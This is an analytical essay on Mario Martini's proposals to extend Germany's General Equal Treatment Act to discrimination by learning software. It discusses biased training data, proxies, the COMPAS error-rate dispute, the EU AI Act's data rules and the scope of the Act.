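# Mario Martini on algorithmic discrimination and German anti-discrimination law

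## Mario Martini's writings and the equality law they address

Mario Martini is a German professor of public law. Since 2017 he has argued that software can disadvantage people because of their sex, ethnic origin or religion without anyone noticing, and that German law is poorly equipped to stop it. He focuses on the General Equal Treatment Act of 2006 (Allgemeines Gleichbehandlungsgesetz, AGG), which forbids discrimination on a short list of grounds in certain areas of life, especially employment. Martini wants lawmakers to extend the Act to more of the decisions that software makes or prepares. He also wants them to make breaches easier to prove in court and to require companies and authorities that use such software on people to check its results.

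Martini is mostly concerned with learning software, which derives its decision rules from data rather than having a programmer write them. A bank may use it to rate loan applicants, or an employer to sort job applications.

### The author and his three texts

Martini came to the subject from administrative law. He wrote his doctoral thesis on environmental law and, according to the publisher Duncker & Humblot, his habilitation, the second thesis that qualifies German academics for a professorship, on how the state uses the market to steer who gets what. In 2017 and 2019, when the three texts appeared, he held a chair at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer and headed the digitalisation programme of the German Research Institute for Public Administration. In 2018 and 2019 he also sat on the Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government. He has since left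 Speyer for a chair in law and digitalisation at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. The university's page *Prof. Mario Martini* dates the appointment from July 2024, while its later profile, *Univ.-Prof. Dr. jur. Mario Martini*, gives October 2024.

The first text is Martini's (2017) article *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* ("Algorithms as a Challenge for the Legal Order"), published in the German law journal JuristenZeitung. Martini named three dangers: concentrated power over markets and opinion, decisions that outsiders cannot follow, and discrimination. He ordered his remedies by when they apply, from checks before a program is used to liability after it causes damage. The article summarised interim findings from a research project, funded by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, on the control of algorithms in the "internet of things".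 Martini also announced a book for the following year.

*Blackbox Algorithmus* (Springer, 2019), which Martini wrote with the collaboration of Michael Kolain and Jan Mysegades, runs to 400 pages, the last 36 of them bibliography. In one chapter title, Martini calls learning software a "risk technology" and takes the state's long-standing administration of risk as a blueprint for regulating it.

The third text is an expert opinion of 1 May 2019 for the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), the federation of German consumer organisations. In *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* ("Outlines of a Control System for Algorithm-Based Decision Processes"), Martini (2019) reused much of the article and the book, as he acknowledged in the first footnote, and referred readers to the book for most of the literature. The opinion goes further than the earlier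 texts on how dangerous an application must be before each duty applies and on whether Germany or the EU has the power to legislate.

The three texts are therefore stages of one project, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The changes of funder matter less than they might. The opinion's proposal to give consumer associations a wider right to sue plainly suits vzbv, but Martini had already made it in 2017, in work funded by the ministry.

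The Equal Treatment Act plays a small part in Martini's proposals. The article and the opinion each spend less than a page on extending it. The rest deals with labelling, duties to give reasons, risk assessments, supervision and liability, and here Martini borrows freely from other fields. In the opinion, he uses the law governing polluting plants as the model for an operator's continuing duty to carry out checks. In the article, he suggests a "digital package insert" like those for medicines. In 2017 Martini conceded that fears of abuse were so far more common than actual violations of the law, and he preferred a common European answer to a German one.

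### Why the constitution does not settle the matter

Germany had rules against discrimination long before 2006. Article 3 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, declares all people equal before the law and gives men and women equal rights. It also forbids the state to favour or disfavour anyone because of sex, parentage, race, language, homeland and origin, faith, or religious or political opinions, and forbids disadvantage because of disability. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer, non-exhaustive list that also includes social origin, genetic features, property, age and sexual orientation. Martini cites both articles as the standard and remarks that such prohibitions are foreign to the binary nature of software.

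But these articles apply to public bodies. Article 1 of the Basic Law binds the legislature, the administration and the courts to the basic rights, and Article 51 applies the Charter to the EU's institutions and, when they implement EU law, to its member states. Article 3 therefore directly binds a public university that allocates places by software, but not a private bank or landlord. Private firms have basic rights of their own, including the freedom to choose whom they do business with.

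Basic rights affect private firms indirectly, through the way judges interpret private law. Since its Lüth judgment of 1958, the Federal Constitutional Court has required judges to read private law in the light of these rights, especially where a statute uses an open term such as "good morals". In 2018 the Court ruled against a football fan whom the clubs had banned from stadiums across the country, but it held that organisers who open an event to the general public may not exclude individuals without an objective reason if exclusion seriously affects their participation in social life. Martini likewise takes the view that software operators, as private parties, are not directly bound by the basic rights, but that the rights still influence their dealings, above all where a person's chances in life are at stake.

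That is somewhat too cautious for the Charter. In Egenberger, also decided in 2018, a woman without a denomination had applied for a post with a Protestant organisation in Germany that asked for church membership. The European Court of Justice held that the Charter's ban on religious discrimination is sufficient in itself to give individuals a right they can invoke against each other. The judgment strengthens claimants' position only in fields that EU law already covers, so it does not close the gaps that worry Martini.

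### The EU directives and the Equal Treatment Act

The EU has legislated against discrimination by private parties through separate directives for different grounds of discrimination, rather than through a single rule. Directives oblige member states to pass their own laws and do not by themselves impose duties on private firms. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026), a bill to reform Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, lists the four directives that Germany implemented through the Act.

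| Directive | Ground | Main areas |
|---|---|---|
| 2000/43/EC | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, education, social protection, goods and services |
| 2000/78/EC | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work |
| 2004/113/EC | Sex | Goods and services |
| 2006/54/EC | Sex | Work |

The EU directives protect against discrimination most widely on the ground of ethnic origin. They cover age, religion, disability and sexual orientation only at work. The German parliament put all the grounds into one statute, in force since 18 August 2006, and in places went beyond what the directives require. For example, an older customer can invoke the Act against some businesses, although no directive demands it. The areas of life the Act covers, set out in sections 2 and 19, still reflect the directives' uneven protection.

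Section 1 sets out a closed list of protected grounds: race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual identity. It omits language, nationality, income, social background and political opinion, although Article 3 of the Basic Law protects political opinion against the state. For everyday contracts, section 19 also excludes non-religious belief.

The Act's list of protected grounds decided a case in Stuttgart in 2010. A woman from eastern Germany applied for a job and got her papers back marked "Ossi", slang for an East German, with a minus sign beside it. She sued under the Act and lost because the labour court did not regard East Germans as an ethnic group. Software can also disadvantage people whom the list does not clearly protect. Martini describes automated hiring that rejects applicants called Mandy, Kevin or Mohammed more often because the program associates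 such names with low reliability. An applicant called Mohammed can point to ethnic origin or religion, but those called Kevin or Mandy, names Germans tend to associate with class or with the East, have no obvious ground to rely on.

The federal government's current reform bill would leave the list as it is, except for changing the word *Alter*, which can also mean old age, to *Lebensalter*, age in years. The bill had its first reading in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 11 June 2026 (Hausding, *Erste Lesung zur Novelle des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes*, 2026). Experts disagreed about it at a committee hearing on 5 October (Bundestag, *Expertenstreit um die Novelle zum Antidiskriminierungsgesetz*, 2026). It was still pending at the end of that month, and von Stosch judged that it would only partly achieve the promised improvement in protection (*Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen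 Diskriminierungsschutz*, 2026).

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Section 3 of the Act defines the two main forms of discrimination, and the difference between them matters a great deal for software.

Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably, because of a protected ground, than another person in a comparable situation is, has been or would be treated. Because the comparison can be hypothetical, the victim need not find a real person who was treated better. A doorman who turns a man away from a nightclub because of his skin colour discriminates directly. So does an employer who rejects a woman because she is pregnant, since the Act treats pregnancy discrimination as sex discrimination. The rule on pregnancy currently applies only to working life, but the Bundesregierung wants to extend it to the other areas the Act covers.

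An operator can justify direct discrimination only where the Act provides an exception. The main exception at work is section 8, which applies when the characteristic is an essential and decisive requirement of the job, the purpose is legitimate and the requirement is proportionate. A theatre, for example, may seek a woman to play a female role. Separate, broader exceptions cover age and religious employers. The bill would rewrite the one for religious employers to fit recent judgments, including Egenberger. For everyday contracts, section 20 allows different treatment for an objective reason, such as protecting privacy through women-only hours at a swimming pool. This justification does not apply to ethnic origin, so the nightclub has no defence.

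Indirect discrimination involves a rule, criterion or practice that looks neutral because it does not mention a protected ground, but that can put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Greece, for instance, once required both male and female candidates for its police academies to be at least 1.70 metres tall. In its 2017 Kalliri judgment, the European Court of Justice observed that such a minimum excludes far more women than men.

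That alone does not make a rule unlawful. Under section 3, there is no indirect discrimination if a legitimate aim objectively justifies the rule and the means are appropriate and necessary. A rule with a legitimate aim can therefore still fail because of its means. In the Greek case, the Court accepted the aim of a police force fit for its work but doubted the means, because some police duties take little physical strength and a fitness test would find suitable candidates with less harm to women. Justification is part of the definition of indirect discrimination and can rest on any legitimate aim, whereas direct discrimination is lawful only under one of the specific exceptions.

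Neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires an intention to harm. This matters to Martini's argument because a program has no intentions and its operator may have had good ones. Martini regards indirect discrimination as the particular challenge of learning software because its cause can lie in the data. The definition of indirect discrimination covers criteria that nobody chose with a protected group in mind, but it also lets an operator reply that a criterion predicts something the business legitimately needs to know. A statistical disparity is therefore a starting point for the legal argument and is not enough to settle it.

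### Neutral towards technology, but fragmentary

Martini wrote in 2017 that the Equal Treatment Act is neutral towards technology and already covers software-based procedures. The Act's wording supports this. Sections 1 and 3 concern grounds, treatment and criteria, and do not distinguish between a criterion applied by a clerk and one applied by a program. If an employer uses software to reject applicants, the rejection therefore still counts as the employer's treatment of them.

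Martini criticizes the Act as "fragmentary", the word he used in the opinion two years later. It allows some kinds of unequal treatment, and his example is a price that depends on how much a customer seems willing to pay. It also does not cover every area of life in which discrimination can happen, but concentrates on work, education, social matters and mass transactions. A shop that charges more to people with expensive laptops does not violate the Act, even in an area the Act covers, because a taste for expensive laptops is not a protected ground. Religion is a protected ground, but when software disadvantages someone because of religion, the decision may still fall outside the areas the Act covers.

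Anyone who wants to use the Act against learning software must ask which decisions the Act covers and who can prove a breach. Section 22 helps claimants with proof, but a breach may still be hard to prove when the reasons for a decision lie inside a program that the victim cannot inspect and the operator may not understand.

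## How learning software comes to disadvantage protected groups

A program can disadvantage women or Muslims even if it isn't given anyone's sex or religion. To explain this, Martini follows the software from design to results and finds a possible source of inequality at every stage.

### From the designer's goal to the next decision

Designers first choose what the software should predict. Martini argues that this choice typically follows the economic interests of the people behind the program rather than the values of the community. For example, a bank that wants fewer loan defaults gets a model that reduces defaults. The model is not designed to give all ethnic groups equal access to credit unless someone adds that goal.

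The software then derives its rules from training data, records of past cases. If those cases reflect prejudice or unequal conditions, so will the rules. In the 2019 opinion, Martini describes a program that selects promising pupils for a support scheme. If pupils from a certain neighbourhood, or with a certain way of speaking, did less well on average in the past, the program will probably count those features against later applicants.

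In *Discriminatory AI and the Law*, von Ungern-Sternberg (2022) distinguishes sampling bias from labelling bias, two faults in past data that Martini treats together. Sampling bias means that the data contain too many or too few cases from one group. Police officers who mostly stop people of colour will detect more offences among them, and the records then suggest a link between skin colour and crime that partly reflects whom the police stopped. Labelling bias means that the data record somebody's opinion as fact. A program trained on job references learns to predict what referees write, including their prejudices.

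The software finds correlations in these data. Martini's example is that teenagers eat a lot of chocolate and often have acne, which does not prove that chocolate causes acne. *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen* (Kolleck and Orwat 2020), a background paper from the technology assessment office that advises the Bundestag, describes a more serious case. A hospital program rated chronically ill patients as less likely to die than patients who had only pneumonia. The chronically ill patients had survived more often, but only because doctors had treated them intensively, which the training data did not show.

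A bank may not care why a correlation holds as long as it predicts who repays, but some correlations run through proxies, which are permitted data points that go together with a protected ground. A first name can indicate ethnic origin, and working hours can indicate sex. Deleting the column for sex or origin therefore does little to prevent bias, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the practice ineffective. Proxies are also harder to spot than open use of a protected ground, because the formula doesn't name the ground. By contrast, the Austrian employment service published the formula it uses to estimate jobseekers' prospects, and anyone could read that it deducts points for being a woman and further points for women with care duties, but not for men with them.

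When the program assesses a new applicant, it applies the pattern it found in a group to that person. Martini objects that people are increasingly treated differently because of the groups they belong to rather than their own qualities. This is a fair description, but people made decisions this way long before computers. Economists call it statistical discrimination, to distinguish it from discrimination out of dislike. Von Ungern-Sternberg gives the example of an age limit for pilots, which grounds some people who can still fly well. Software applies such generalisations to far more people and builds them from far more characteristics. It also has the advantage that its error rate is easier to calculate than that of a personnel manager's hunches.

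In Martini's last step, the decisions reinforce the inequality they came from. Von Ungern-Sternberg's account of credit data shows how this can happen. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so its mistakes about them never show up in the data for the next version of the model. Martini says only that software *can* entrench inequality in this way. He is right to be cautious, because we can't infer from the mechanism alone how often it operates or how strongly.

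### An appraisal system that rewards long hours

Martini's best example is an employer's appraisal system. The software finds that hours worked are a good indicator of an "excellent" rating and starts to grade staff accordingly. He concludes that this is in principle indirect discrimination against women, because far more women than men work part-time to look after their families.

For example, suppose a company employs 100 women, 50 of them part-time, and 100 men, 10 of them part-time. The system rates half of all full-timers and a tenth of all part-timers as excellent. It therefore gives that rating to 30% of the women (25 full-timers and 5 part-timers) and 46% of the men (45 full-timers and 1 part-timer). The system has no data on sex, and a man and a woman with the same hours have the same chance of an excellent rating. Women still do worse as a group, only because more of them work part-time.

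The system treats part-time men just as badly, so this is not direct discrimination. It fits the first half of the definition of indirect discrimination because working hours are a neutral-looking criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage. Section 3 of the Equal Treatment Act sets no numerical threshold, but a woman's chance here is only about two thirds of a man's, which should be enough to make the employer justify the criterion. Martini's conclusion holds only if the employer cannot do so.

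Rewarding good work is a legitimate aim. Whether using hours is an appropriate and necessary way to do so depends on what "excellent" meant in the training data. If it was based on managers' past ratings, the system has learned the managers' preferences, which may have favored people who stayed late. If it was based on sales, full-timers would rate higher partly because they have more time to sell. Sales per hour would then measure performance at least as well and do less harm to women, so using total hours would not be necessary.

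The European Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in a 1991 case that did not involve software. The city of Hamburg made part-time employees wait longer for a higher pay grade, on the theory that people who work more hours gain more experience. In its Nimz judgment, the Court called this a generalisation and required the employer to show that more hours bring relevant experience in the particular job. An employer might be able to show this for surgeons, for example, but would find it harder for routine office work.

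Part-time staff in Germany have a second argument, which does not depend on sex. The Part-Time and Fixed-Term Employment Act forbids employers from treating them worse than comparable full-time staff because they work part-time, unless there is an objective reason. The ten part-time men in the example could rely on it too.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Martini's best-known example is less reliable. It concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In the 2017 article, he writes that COMPAS was meant to counteract ethnic prejudice in Wisconsin but did the opposite. He says its forecasts for Black people were well above their actual rate of reoffending, and that the gap was twice as large as for white people.

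Martini cites "Machine Bias", a 2016 investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica. The reporters obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

| Share of defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| With a higher-risk score, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
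| With a low-risk score, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Who reoffended, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

Martini's "twice" comes from the first row. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a bad score. That is a serious finding, but it does not mean that the forecasts exceeded the actual rate of reoffending. Testing that requires looking at how many of the people who received a given score went on to reoffend, as the third row does. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that the same score stood for about the same risk whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Martini accuses COMPAS of poor calibration, but the evidence he cites shows unequal error rates.

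Kolleck and Orwat mistakenly report that 45% of Black people in the high-risk group stayed law-abiding, against 24% of white people. Those percentages belong to the first row of the table. Among people with a higher-risk score, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend.

In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both sides, and Alexandra Chouldechova independently reached a similar result. Suppose, in another invented example, that a score flags 60% of future reoffenders in each of two groups, and that 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

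- In a group of 100 people of whom 50 will reoffend, it catches 30 of them and flags 50 people in all. The other 20 are false alarms, which is 40% of the 50 harmless people.
- In a group of 100 people of whom 25 will reoffend, it catches 15 of them and flags 25 people in all. The other 10 are false alarms, which is 13% of the 75 harmless people.

The score is equally reliable for both groups, yet a person who would not reoffend is three times as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to the first group. This conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the forecasts are perfect. If the groups' risks differ, a designer can still equalise the error rates, but the same score will then stand for different risks in different groups. Von Ungern-Sternberg therefore slightly overstates the problem when she writes that similar error rates are mathematically impossible in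 this case. She rightly concludes that designers decide how to distribute the errors and that lawmakers could regulate that decision.

Both sides also relied on new charges, which are an imperfect measure of whether a defendant reoffended because they record what police and prosecutors did. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can match the charges perfectly and still exaggerate how dangerous Black defendants are. Martini may therefore be right that COMPAS overstated their risk, but ProPublica's figures cannot show it.

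### Martini's remedies at the source

Martini traces much indirect discrimination to the data, so he wants the law to intervene there. In 2017 he suggested an official inspection before software is used, which he called an "Algorithmen-TÜV" after the bodies that inspect German cars. It would also check whether the training met standard requirements. He intended it mainly for public authorities and for especially sensitive or dangerous private uses. The 2019 opinion also proposes requiring operators to choose and check training data so as to prevent discrimination.

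Such a check could work well for the appraisal system, because someone who looked at the old ratings before training might notice how closely they followed working hours and could replace them with a measure of performance per hour. More representative data would not help, because the 200 employees in the example are the entire workforce and the data already reflect its unequal division of part-time work.

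Martini mentions two further possibilities, using standard datasets and tying key data to the context they come from. Standard datasets carry a risk, because a model works reliably only on people who resemble those in its training data. A standard set of personnel files from car factories would suit a hospital badly. Such datasets seem more promising for testing, since an inspector could run every appraisal program on the same fictional staff and compare the ratings. Tying data to their context could, for instance, keep an employer from using an applicant's shopping history. That would remove some proxies, but not working hours, which an employer records for ordinary reasons.

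Martini's most exact demand is that anyone who uses a model for sensitive decisions about people should have to prove a statistically valid connection between the input and the result, and should use only criteria that are both demonstrably relevant and legally permissible. The requirements would be stricter where the possible harm is greater, and a good model would show how uncertain its predictions are. Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act partly addresses this for scoring, but it does not define a valid procedure. Martini wants EU lawmakers to define one and apply it to profiling in general, because he considers section 31 itself incompatible with EU data protection law.

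Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that equality law already contains much of this. An employer who has to justify a disadvantage must show that the profiling predicts something, that no equally good method would do less harm, and that the benefits outweigh the harm that remains. But courts examine this only after a claimant has established a disadvantage, whereas Martini's rule would apply before anyone complains.

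Requiring valid correlations rules out errors of the chocolate-and-acne kind, but a true correlation can still discriminate. Insurers used to charge men and women different premiums on the basis of actuarial statistics. In its Test-Achats judgment of 2011, the European Court of Justice struck down the exception that allowed this, because an exception without a time limit contradicted the directive's own goal of equal treatment. The Court did not find the statistics false. Von Ungern-Sternberg suggests that car insurers look at how people drive, which probably predicts accidents much better than their age or sex.

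Martini's phrase "legally permissible" allows for this, but it does not specify which proxies an operator should give up. The operator may even offer proof of validity in court as part of its justification.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes up several of these ideas. Its Article 10 applies to high-risk systems trained with data. Software for recruiting and evaluating employees counts as high-risk, so the article would cover Martini's appraisal system. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or have them developed, must examine where their data come from, what assumptions they make and whether the data contain biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. They must look especially at cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, the loop that Martini described. They must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent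 and reduce such biases.

Article 10(3) requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Paragraph 4 requires providers to take account of the setting in which people will use the system. This differs from Martini's idea of tying data to their original context, because it does not forbid the use of data from other contexts. Article 10 also does not prescribe standard datasets or require proof that each criterion is valid.

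Martini addresses the operator, whom the AI Act calls the deployer, but the Act places the main duties, those in Article 10, on the provider. Deployers have a narrower duty under Article 26 to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. How much a provider must do is still unclear. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists as open questions which biases make a model discriminatory and what evidence would show sufficient efforts to correct them. Technical standards could answer some of these questions, but they are late.

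As of December 2026, Article 10 does not yet apply. It was due to apply to employment software from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use or on the market by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore introduce an appraisal system in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 10 applying to it.

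Testing whether software disadvantages an ethnic or religious group requires knowing who belongs to that group, and data protection law restricts the use of this information. Article 10(5) of the original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which has applied since 27 July 2026 and extends the exception to deployers and other AI systems. Providers and deployers may use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and where other data, such as anonymised or synthetic data, would not be effective. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

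*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that providers who interpret such conditions for themselves may do so inconsistently and at the expense of data protection. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions into a checklist, though it still cites the old paragraph number. The checklist includes whether the system logs every access and whether the company has explained in writing why other data would not suffice.

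Sex and age are not sensitive data in this sense, so the employer in Martini's example could compare the ratings of women and men under the ordinary data protection rules, without relying on Article 4a. It would need Article 4a to compare ethnic or religious groups. Deployers may now run the kind of check that Martini wanted to make compulsory, but Article 4a expressly does not oblige them to look for bias.

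## Which decisions the Equal Treatment Act covers and how Martini would extend it

Section 2(1) of the Equal Treatment Act lists the eight areas of life in which the Act applies. Four concern work: access to jobs and promotion, pay and conditions, vocational training, and membership of unions and professional bodies. The others are social protection (including health care), social benefits, education, and goods and services available to the public, including housing.

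Section 2 only defines the Act's scope. Section 7 prohibits discrimination against employees and job applicants, and section 19 prohibits it in private contracts. For state social benefits, section 2 refers to separate rules in the Social Code.

For most protected grounds, Section 19 applies to only two kinds of contract, a much narrower scope than the phrase "goods and services available to the public" suggests. The first is the mass transaction, such as the sale of a cinema ticket, which a business typically concludes with anyone, on comparable terms and in a large number of cases. A contract can also qualify if the customer's identity plays only a minor role. The second is private insurance, which the Act includes even though insurers look closely at each customer's risk.

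Section 19(2) also forbids ethnic discrimination in other private contracts if they concern social protection, social benefits, education or publicly available goods and services. An advertisement, a shop window or a website is enough to make an offer public, according to *Coded Bias* (2023), a legal opinion by the law professors Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. Section 19 does not cover family and inheritance law, or contracts that create a special closeness or trust between the parties.

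### Five decisions under the current Act

The Equal Treatment Act applies if a company's recruiting program rejects every applicant over 55, because section 2 expressly includes selection criteria for jobs. In hiring, the Act covers every protected ground and makes no exception for small employers. The rejected applicants may still find it hard to prove what the program did.

Suppose a bank refuses a 70-year-old homeowner a renovation loan because of the customer's age. A loan that depends on an individual assessment traditionally doesn't count as a mass transaction, so the Act doesn't cover the refusal. BAGSO, the federation of German senior citizens' organisations, complains that this limit lets banks refuse older people necessary loans even when they can offer security. If the bank had refused because of the customer's Turkish origin, section 19(2) would apply, since banks offer loans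 to the public.

Many borrowers, however, never negotiate. They enter their details on a website and a program calculates a score. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh argue that section 19 already covers these loans as mass transactions. They reason that although the terms may differ between customers, the bank varies them only to improve its own position and doesn't care who the customer is. Their argument is persuasive for a standard loan that anyone above a certain score can have. It is less persuasive when the software sets a different interest rate for each person, because section 19 requires comparable terms.

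Under section 19(5), letting a flat for more than temporary use is normally not a mass transaction if the landlord lets no more than 50 flats. A landlord with twelve flats can therefore usually reject an applicant for being Muslim, gay or disabled without breaching the Act. The Act still generally prohibits such landlords from rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin. The Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *20 Jahre Gleichbehandlungsgesetz* (2026) reports that a woman with a Pakistani name won damages under the Act after she could not get a viewing appointment for a flat. But if the landlord lives in the same building, the exception for close relationships may remove even that protection. The federal government's reform bill would relax the mass-transaction and small-landlord limits only for sex discrimination, where the European Commission has objected to them since 2015.

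In the other two cases, the Act covers the area of life but may not protect the customer. Martini writes that an online shop can quietly offer a well-off Apple user a different price than a thriftier user of a cheap Medion computer. He cites a 2012 Wall Street Journal article about the travel site Orbitz, but according to its headline, the site only steered Mac users to pricier hotels. Section 19 applies to both practices because they involve mass transactions, but a customer would have to show that the computer is a proxy for a protected ground, such as age or sex.

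Decisions based on postcode can put an ethnic group at a disadvantage. Martini says that people who live in Neukölln, a district of Berlin, or by Mainz's main station must expect worse credit terms, or may not be allowed to pay by invoice, when equally solvent people in Berlin's Charlottenburg would have no trouble. Suppose an online shop has 10,000 customers in a city and refuses payment by invoice to the 1,000 who live in one district. Half the customers in that district are of Turkish origin, compared with a tenth of those elsewhere. The shop then refuses payment by invoice to 500 of its 1,400 customers of Turkish origin (36%) and 500 of its 8,600 other customers (6%). It would have to justify the rule, even though a customer's own payment record would probably predict default better. If the district had the same ethnic mix as the rest of the city, its residents would be just as badly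 off but could not complain of ethnic discrimination.

The European Court of Justice decided a similar case, CHEZ, in 2015. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a district where mostly Roma lived, while meters elsewhere were at a normal height. The Court held that the shopkeeper who complained could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination even though she was not Roma, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. On that reasoning, a customer in the blocked district who is not of Turkish origin could also sue the online shop.

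### The proposal for a new number 9

Martini suggested in 2017 that lawmakers consider adding a number 9 to section 2(1) of the Equal Treatment Act. It would cover unequal treatment between private parties that is "based on an algorithm-based data evaluation or an automated decision-making procedure". In 2019, he repeated this wording but no longer confined it to private parties, and he named section 19(1) as an alternative place for it. He aimed to turn the Act into an anti-discrimination law for algorithm-based procedures in all areas of life.

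Because of the word "or", the rule would also cover final decisions made by a person, as long as they are based on a computer's evaluation of data. Martini had criticised Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, for failing to cover such cases. His number 9 would also apply to software that does not learn, such as a program with fixed rules that deducts points for every year of age above 60.

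Applied to the five cases, the proposal would have the following effect.

| Decision | Current Act | With number 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Job filter | Applies on every protected ground | No change |
| Negotiated loan | Applies only to ethnic origin | Applies on every protected ground if the bank relies on software |
| Flat from a small landlord | Normally applies only to ethnic origin | Applies on every protected ground if the landlord relies on software |
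| Dearer offer to Apple users | Applies, but there is no protected ground unless the computer is a proxy | No change |
| Worse terms for a postcode | Applies; unlawful if the postcode is an unjustified proxy | No change |

Number 9 would therefore mainly give religion, disability, age, sex and sexual identity the protection that ethnic origin already has. It could also reach contracts not offered to the public, such as an investment open only to people whom a program has selected. This would be a real gain, but smaller than an Act for "all areas of life" suggests, and smaller still if Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh are right that scored loans are already mass transactions.

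The choice between putting the new rule in section 2 or in section 19(1) matters more than Martini implies by presenting them as alternatives. Section 2 contains no prohibition, so adding number 9 there might achieve little for loans or flats. Section 19(1) would still forbid discrimination only in mass transactions and insurance, and section 19(2) refers only to numbers 5 to 8. Putting the rule in section 19(1) would solve that problem, but Martini notes that legal scholars disagree about whether section 2 also limits section 19(1). If it does, the new rule would still not cover contracts outside the eight areas listed in section 2. Lawmakers who want Martini's result should amend both sections.

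### Objections to singling out software

The most obvious weakness is that number 9 would widen the areas of life the Act covers without adding a protected ground. Martini uses the Apple user and the resident near Mainz station to show how software discriminates, yet his amendment would help neither of them unless the computer or the address is a proxy for a protected characteristic. He can reply that equality law protects people from disadvantages tied to characteristics such as religion or disability, and that a general ban on charging richer customers more would have little to do with that. Other law can deal with the secrecy of such prices. Since May 2022, online traders in Germany have had to tell consumers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. Martini's proposal is therefore defensible, but some of his examples don't support it.

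A second difficulty is that the same decision could be lawful when a clerk makes it and unlawful when software does. If an employee of the landlord with twelve flats goes through the applications by hand and removes the Muslims, the Act normally doesn't apply. If a program ranks Muslims lower because of some correlation in its data, the Act would apply under number 9, although the employee's conduct is surely no better. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh object to a blanket clause for this reason. The Act applies in areas of life where discrimination does particular harm, however it comes about, and otherwise leaves people free to choose their contracting partners.

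The best reply is that an applicant rejected by one prejudiced landlord can try the next, but may face the same ranking everywhere if hundreds of landlords use the same portal. Software also weakens the case for the exception, since a landlord who leaves the choice to a statistical model is hardly exercising the personal judgement the exception is meant to protect. Scale is a good reason to cover widely used rankings, but it does not justify treating a landlord's own spreadsheet more strictly than the same landlord's handwritten list.

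The term "algorithm-based" could cover even simple data processing. In the 2017 article, Martini defines a computer algorithm as a procedure that can be written in a programming language and that a computer uses to complete a task in a finite time. Sorting applicants by income in a spreadsheet fits this definition, and few businesses now conclude a contract without evaluating some data. If the term is read this broadly, an exception for clerks would apply to almost nobody.

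The words "based on" help limit the scope of number 9. The unequal treatment must result from the data evaluation, so it isn't enough that a shop uses a card terminal or emails its contracts. Overbreadth would also do less harm here than in a licensing rule, because a business covered by number 9 would not need a permit and would only have to avoid unjustified discrimination. Small businesses would still face claims and legal costs that they don't face today.

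Lawmakers could narrow the clause with three categories that Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh take from the Data Ethics Commission's 2019 report. In algorithm-based decisions, people use information from a system. In algorithm-driven decisions, the system leaves them little room to decide otherwise. In algorithm-determined decisions, no person takes part. Number 9 covers all three. Leaving out algorithm-based decisions would exempt the landlord with the spreadsheet, but banks could then argue that their loan officers had been free to ignore the score.

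A threshold based on risk would avoid this. Martini proposes such thresholds for other duties in the opinion, for example whether a use of software can shut consumers out of an important area of life, but he includes none in his broad number 9.

### Abusive claims and the narrower version

Martini offered a more cautious version in 2019 for a different reason. He warned of the Act's long history of abusive compensation claims by "AGG-Hopper", people who apply for jobs only to be rejected and then demand money. He therefore suggested that lawmakers could either attach extensive exceptions to the general clause or leave it out and add only selected fields. These fields would cover decisions that affect basic rights and can have a lasting effect on people's life plans, such as consumer contracts concluded on the basis of scoring. Lawmakers could also add particular risky methods, such as face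 recognition.

BDA (2026), the confederation of German employers' associations, says that people already abuse some of the compensation claims under the Act. The law firm Loschelder (2026), which also takes the employers' side, reports that many employers had hoped the current reform would curb AGG-Hopping. It expects the planned longer deadline for claims to encourage the practice instead.

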